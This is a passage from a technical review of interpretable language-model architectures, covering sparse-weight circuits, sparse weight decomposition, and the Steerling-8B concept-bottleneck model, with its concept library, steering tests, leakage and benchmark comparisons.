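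Later work has trained models with more nonzero weights but much weaker sparsity. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict steps in simple logical proofs, setting between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. Even the sparsest version has about 42 million nonzero weights. Sheng and Fu compared circuits in a dense model and a 75%-sparse model that could both do the tasks. The connections that mattered most in each had an overlap of 0.16, about the same as random selections. This weakens the hope that circuits found in a sparse model will show what to look for in a dense one, at least at the level of individual connections. They did not measure whether the sparse models' circuits were more readable than a dense model's.

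*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model and leaves its weights dense, but reduces how many earlier tokens each attention head uses. In GPT-2, this left 0.22% of the attention links between tokens and raised the loss from 3.48 to about 3.50.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $A$ and $B$. They choose the sparse matrices to give nearly the same output on typical activations $h$:

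$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero weights in } A \text{ and } B$$

Each intermediate coordinate is a unit that reads a few inputs through a column of $A$ and writes to a few outputs through a row of $B$. Applying this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a model with 26.8 million nonzero weights in total. After those weights were fine-tuned, the model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

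The two models had circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, or even improved it, so the search had missed what the model relied on. But that model had only about 68% fewer weights than GPT-2's dense layers and no limit on its activations. Because it was a much milder version of OpenAI's design, its failures are weak evidence about models in which only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

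Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model than anyone has trained with such sparse weights. They replaced only one of its MLP matrices and left the rest of the model dense. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than a transcoder's circuits at the same loss.

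## Models trained to use named concepts

Even when few neurons fire or few weights are nonzero, an analyst has to find out what each unit means. Designers can instead choose each unit's meaning before training. They list concepts, mark where each one appears in the training text, and train one unit of the model to respond to each concept.

The basic design is the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. One part of the model predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input, and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier, for example, might first predict wing colour and beak shape, then use only these to name the species. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues adapted the idea to models that generate data and added unnamed units, because no fixed list covers everything such a model has to represent. Sun and colleagues (2025)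 built language models with concept bottlenecks, but each model used a short list of concepts for a narrow task, such as sorting news by topic.

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest public language model designed to be interpretable. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next token. Its concept layer also works in ordinary next-token models.

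### From hidden state to output

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, place the concept layer after the last transformer layer, just before the matrix that turns the final vector $h$ into token scores. The layer splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed}} + \varepsilon$$

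Each named concept has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, computed from $h$, and a learned vector $K_i$. The 101,196 unnamed units work the same way, but the model learns their meaning by itself. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the named concepts and unnamed units don't account for.

Suppose $h = (2.3, 0.2)$. The concept "medicine" has the vector (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, "sport" has (0, 1) and 0.1, and one unnamed unit has (0.5, 1) and 0.4. The remainder is then (0.3, −0.3). If the output matrix has the row (1, 0.5) for the token "doctor" and (0, 2) for "goal", the scores are:

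| Part | "doctor" | "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.80 | 0 |
| Sport | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Unnamed unit | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Remainder | 0.15 | −0.60 |
| Total | 2.40 | 0.40 |

If these were the only two tokens, "doctor" would have a probability of 88%. Setting "medicine" to zero lowers the score for "doctor" to 0.60 and its probability to 55%. The analyst has to keep the remainder fixed during this edit, because if the model recalculated it, the remainder would offset the change and the scores would stay the same.

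### A concept library made from documents

Guide Labs built its library, called Atlas, from 6.6 million documents:

1. They split the documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens, and had a language model tag each chunk with short phrases such as "fishing techniques". This gave 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 whose tags did not fit together.
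3. The language model named each remaining cluster, and they merged clusters with nearly the same meaning.
4. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

Nearly all the concepts are topics. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment.

The labels are imperfect. A judge model rated how clearly each concept appears in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50. The concepts Steerling learned from, which the smaller model assigned to new text, averaged 2.94.

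These labels apply to a whole chunk, so training has to combine a concept's activations $k_t$ at the chunk's tokens into one probability:

$$P(\text{concept in chunk}) = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.93. (In Steerling, the product covers only the masked tokens.) One strong activation anywhere in the chunk makes this probability high, so the loss does not train a unit to identify which token expresses the concept. Explanations of whole chunks are therefore better supported than explanations of single tokens.

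Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, but a model could score almost as low without telling concepts apart. The smaller model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. At that rate, giving every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would yield a loss of about 0.0022. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting the named concepts in new text.

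### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues used people to check the names. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that concept. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name and rated how clearly the words formed one concept. These raters found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% as incoherent.

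Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the typical Atlas name fits its texts, but the test involved only the library, so it isn't evidence about Steerling. In a test of Steerling itself, a judge model rated how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means a match with minor noise.

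### Steering with a concept

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier description of the design, proposes steering by changing activations directly, as in the "medicine" example. The later method strengthens a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state at every masked position, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The analyst sets the strength so that every concept can add the same amount to the score of the token it promotes most. Because the added vector passes through the remaining layers, the sum in the table no longer predicts the full effect.

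Suppression also lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept promotes. Subtracting the concept's whole contribution would raise the scores of tokens it normally discourages. For a concept about publishing, this subtraction made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. A judge model scored the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality, and they combined the two averages with a harmonic mean:

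| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength, so a concept layer alone was not enough to make the model easy to steer. Further training included examples with added concept vectors, using text with labels for individual tokens. Even after this training, steering did no better overall than a simple prompt had done on the earlier version.

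In an example from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company identifies and suppresses the concepts behind a harmful answer about explosives. Suppression was less successful in an outside test by Basu, Patel and colleagues, who asked Steerling to recognise medical emergencies and other hazards (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026). In the cases physicians wrote for the test, Steerling missed 85 hazards and caught 47. Suppressing 20 concepts associated with the hazard corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

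The test does not rule out useful steering. The version of Steerling that Guide Labs had released was not trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues changed activations in the concept layer instead of adding vectors in earlier layers. The test does show that a steering experiment needs random concepts as a control, because without them the 17 corrections would look like a partial success.

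### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with compute. The layer makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling.

The reported results cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but only Steerling extends the range that far. The ordinary models stop at $10^{20}$ operations, while Steerling used about 760 times as many, and there is no 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer to compare it with. Extrapolating from the smaller models with the layer gives a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This supports the fitted curve for models with the layer, but the layer's effect on loss at Steerling's size is still an extrapolation.

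Comparisons with other companies' models also depend on the benchmarks. Steerling's average over seven benchmarks is higher than those of LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, the two weakest of the six models in the comparison. The lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Average, seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
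| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling's GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during the further training, which included a lot of mathematics. The other models scored higher, but they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Neither difference measures how much the concept layer lowers performance.

Madsen and colleagues also found that their interpretability measures improved with compute. In larger models, for example, concept vectors promoted more closely related tokens. Larger models therefore meet these training goals better, but the measures don't address the main objection to concept bottlenecks.

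### Leakage

A unit trained to carry one concept may also carry other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Its activation might be 0.91 in texts about women's sport and 0.89 in texts about men's. Both values indicate that sport is present, but later weights can use the difference between them. The unit's label would then be incomplete, even though its contribution to the output would still be calculated correctly.

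The risk of leakage depends on whether the output part learns from the true concept labels or from the model's own predicted values, two options described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). Predicted values allow leakage because they can be any number between 0 and 1. Rounding them to 0 or 1 helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains. The pattern of ones and zeros can still encode extra information, since 30 units can form about a billion patterns.

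*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two practical tests on image classifiers:

- Shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain. The labels now contain no information about the answer, so accuracy well above chance means that the concept layer is passing on something else.
- Replace the model's predicted concepts with the true ones. This should help or make no difference. If accuracy falls, the output part was relying on information outside the labels.

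Another method measures leakage as the extra information about the answer that the predicted concepts contain compared with the true ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an excess of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored well because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts.

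To keep the model from hiding extra information in its concept activations, Guide Labs mainly relies on replacing the predicted activations with the true labels during training, always at first and later half the time. In a smaller model, the score for how well concept names match the tokens they promote fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 when this replacement ended early. But Steerling's further training gradually reduced the replacement to zero, so the model could again learn to hide information in its activations. The match score stayed high, but it depends only on the concepts' vectors and doesn't measure what the activations carry. An additional loss discourages linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, which reduces duplication but doesn't stop a named unit from carrying extra information.

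None of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report directly tests for leakage. Retraining Steerling on shuffled labels to test for it would take a lot of compute, but running the same test on one of their small models would not.

### The unnamed remainder

Information can also bypass the named concepts. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to $h$, so the output matrix receives the same vector as it would without the concept layer. This would be true even if the concepts' vectors were random. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls such bypasses a direct route for leakage.

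Ismail and colleagues' December 2025 design had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through named or unnamed units. Madsen and colleagues tested this in a smaller model, where leaving out the remainder lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from about 36% to 31%. They kept the remainder but randomly set some of it to zero during training so that the model would rely on it less.

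Guide Labs answers the objection with two results in its release announcement. The concept layer accounts for over 84% of the contributions to token scores, and removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues later report a share of 87.6%, or 89.3% after instruction training. These results suggest that the model relies little on the remainder.

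The percentages include the unnamed units, so they do not show that the named concepts account for most of Steerling's behaviour. In the worked example, the same calculation gives 63% for "goal", although the named concepts contribute only 13%. An analyst could find out how much of the behaviour the named concepts explain by removing the unnamed units as well as the remainder and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

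### What labelling first gains and gives up

The main advantage over an SAE is that the labels stay the same across training runs. SAE features partly depend on the random seed, so someone has to label them again after each run. With a shared library, an analyst can compare how two models use the same concept, if leakage has not changed what the units encode.

The drawback is that the model has to be trained this way, whereas researchers can add an SAE to a model that people already use. Pretraining Steerling took 320 A100 processors about 21 days, not counting the work of labelling the text.

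The library also limits what an analyst can find, because its concepts come from the content of documents and may not include intermediate steps that the model learned on its own. The unnamed units might represent such steps, but someone has to label them afterwards, as with SAE features. The concept layer also covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that "medicine" raised the score of "doctor", but not how the 32 layers before it identified the text as being about medicine.
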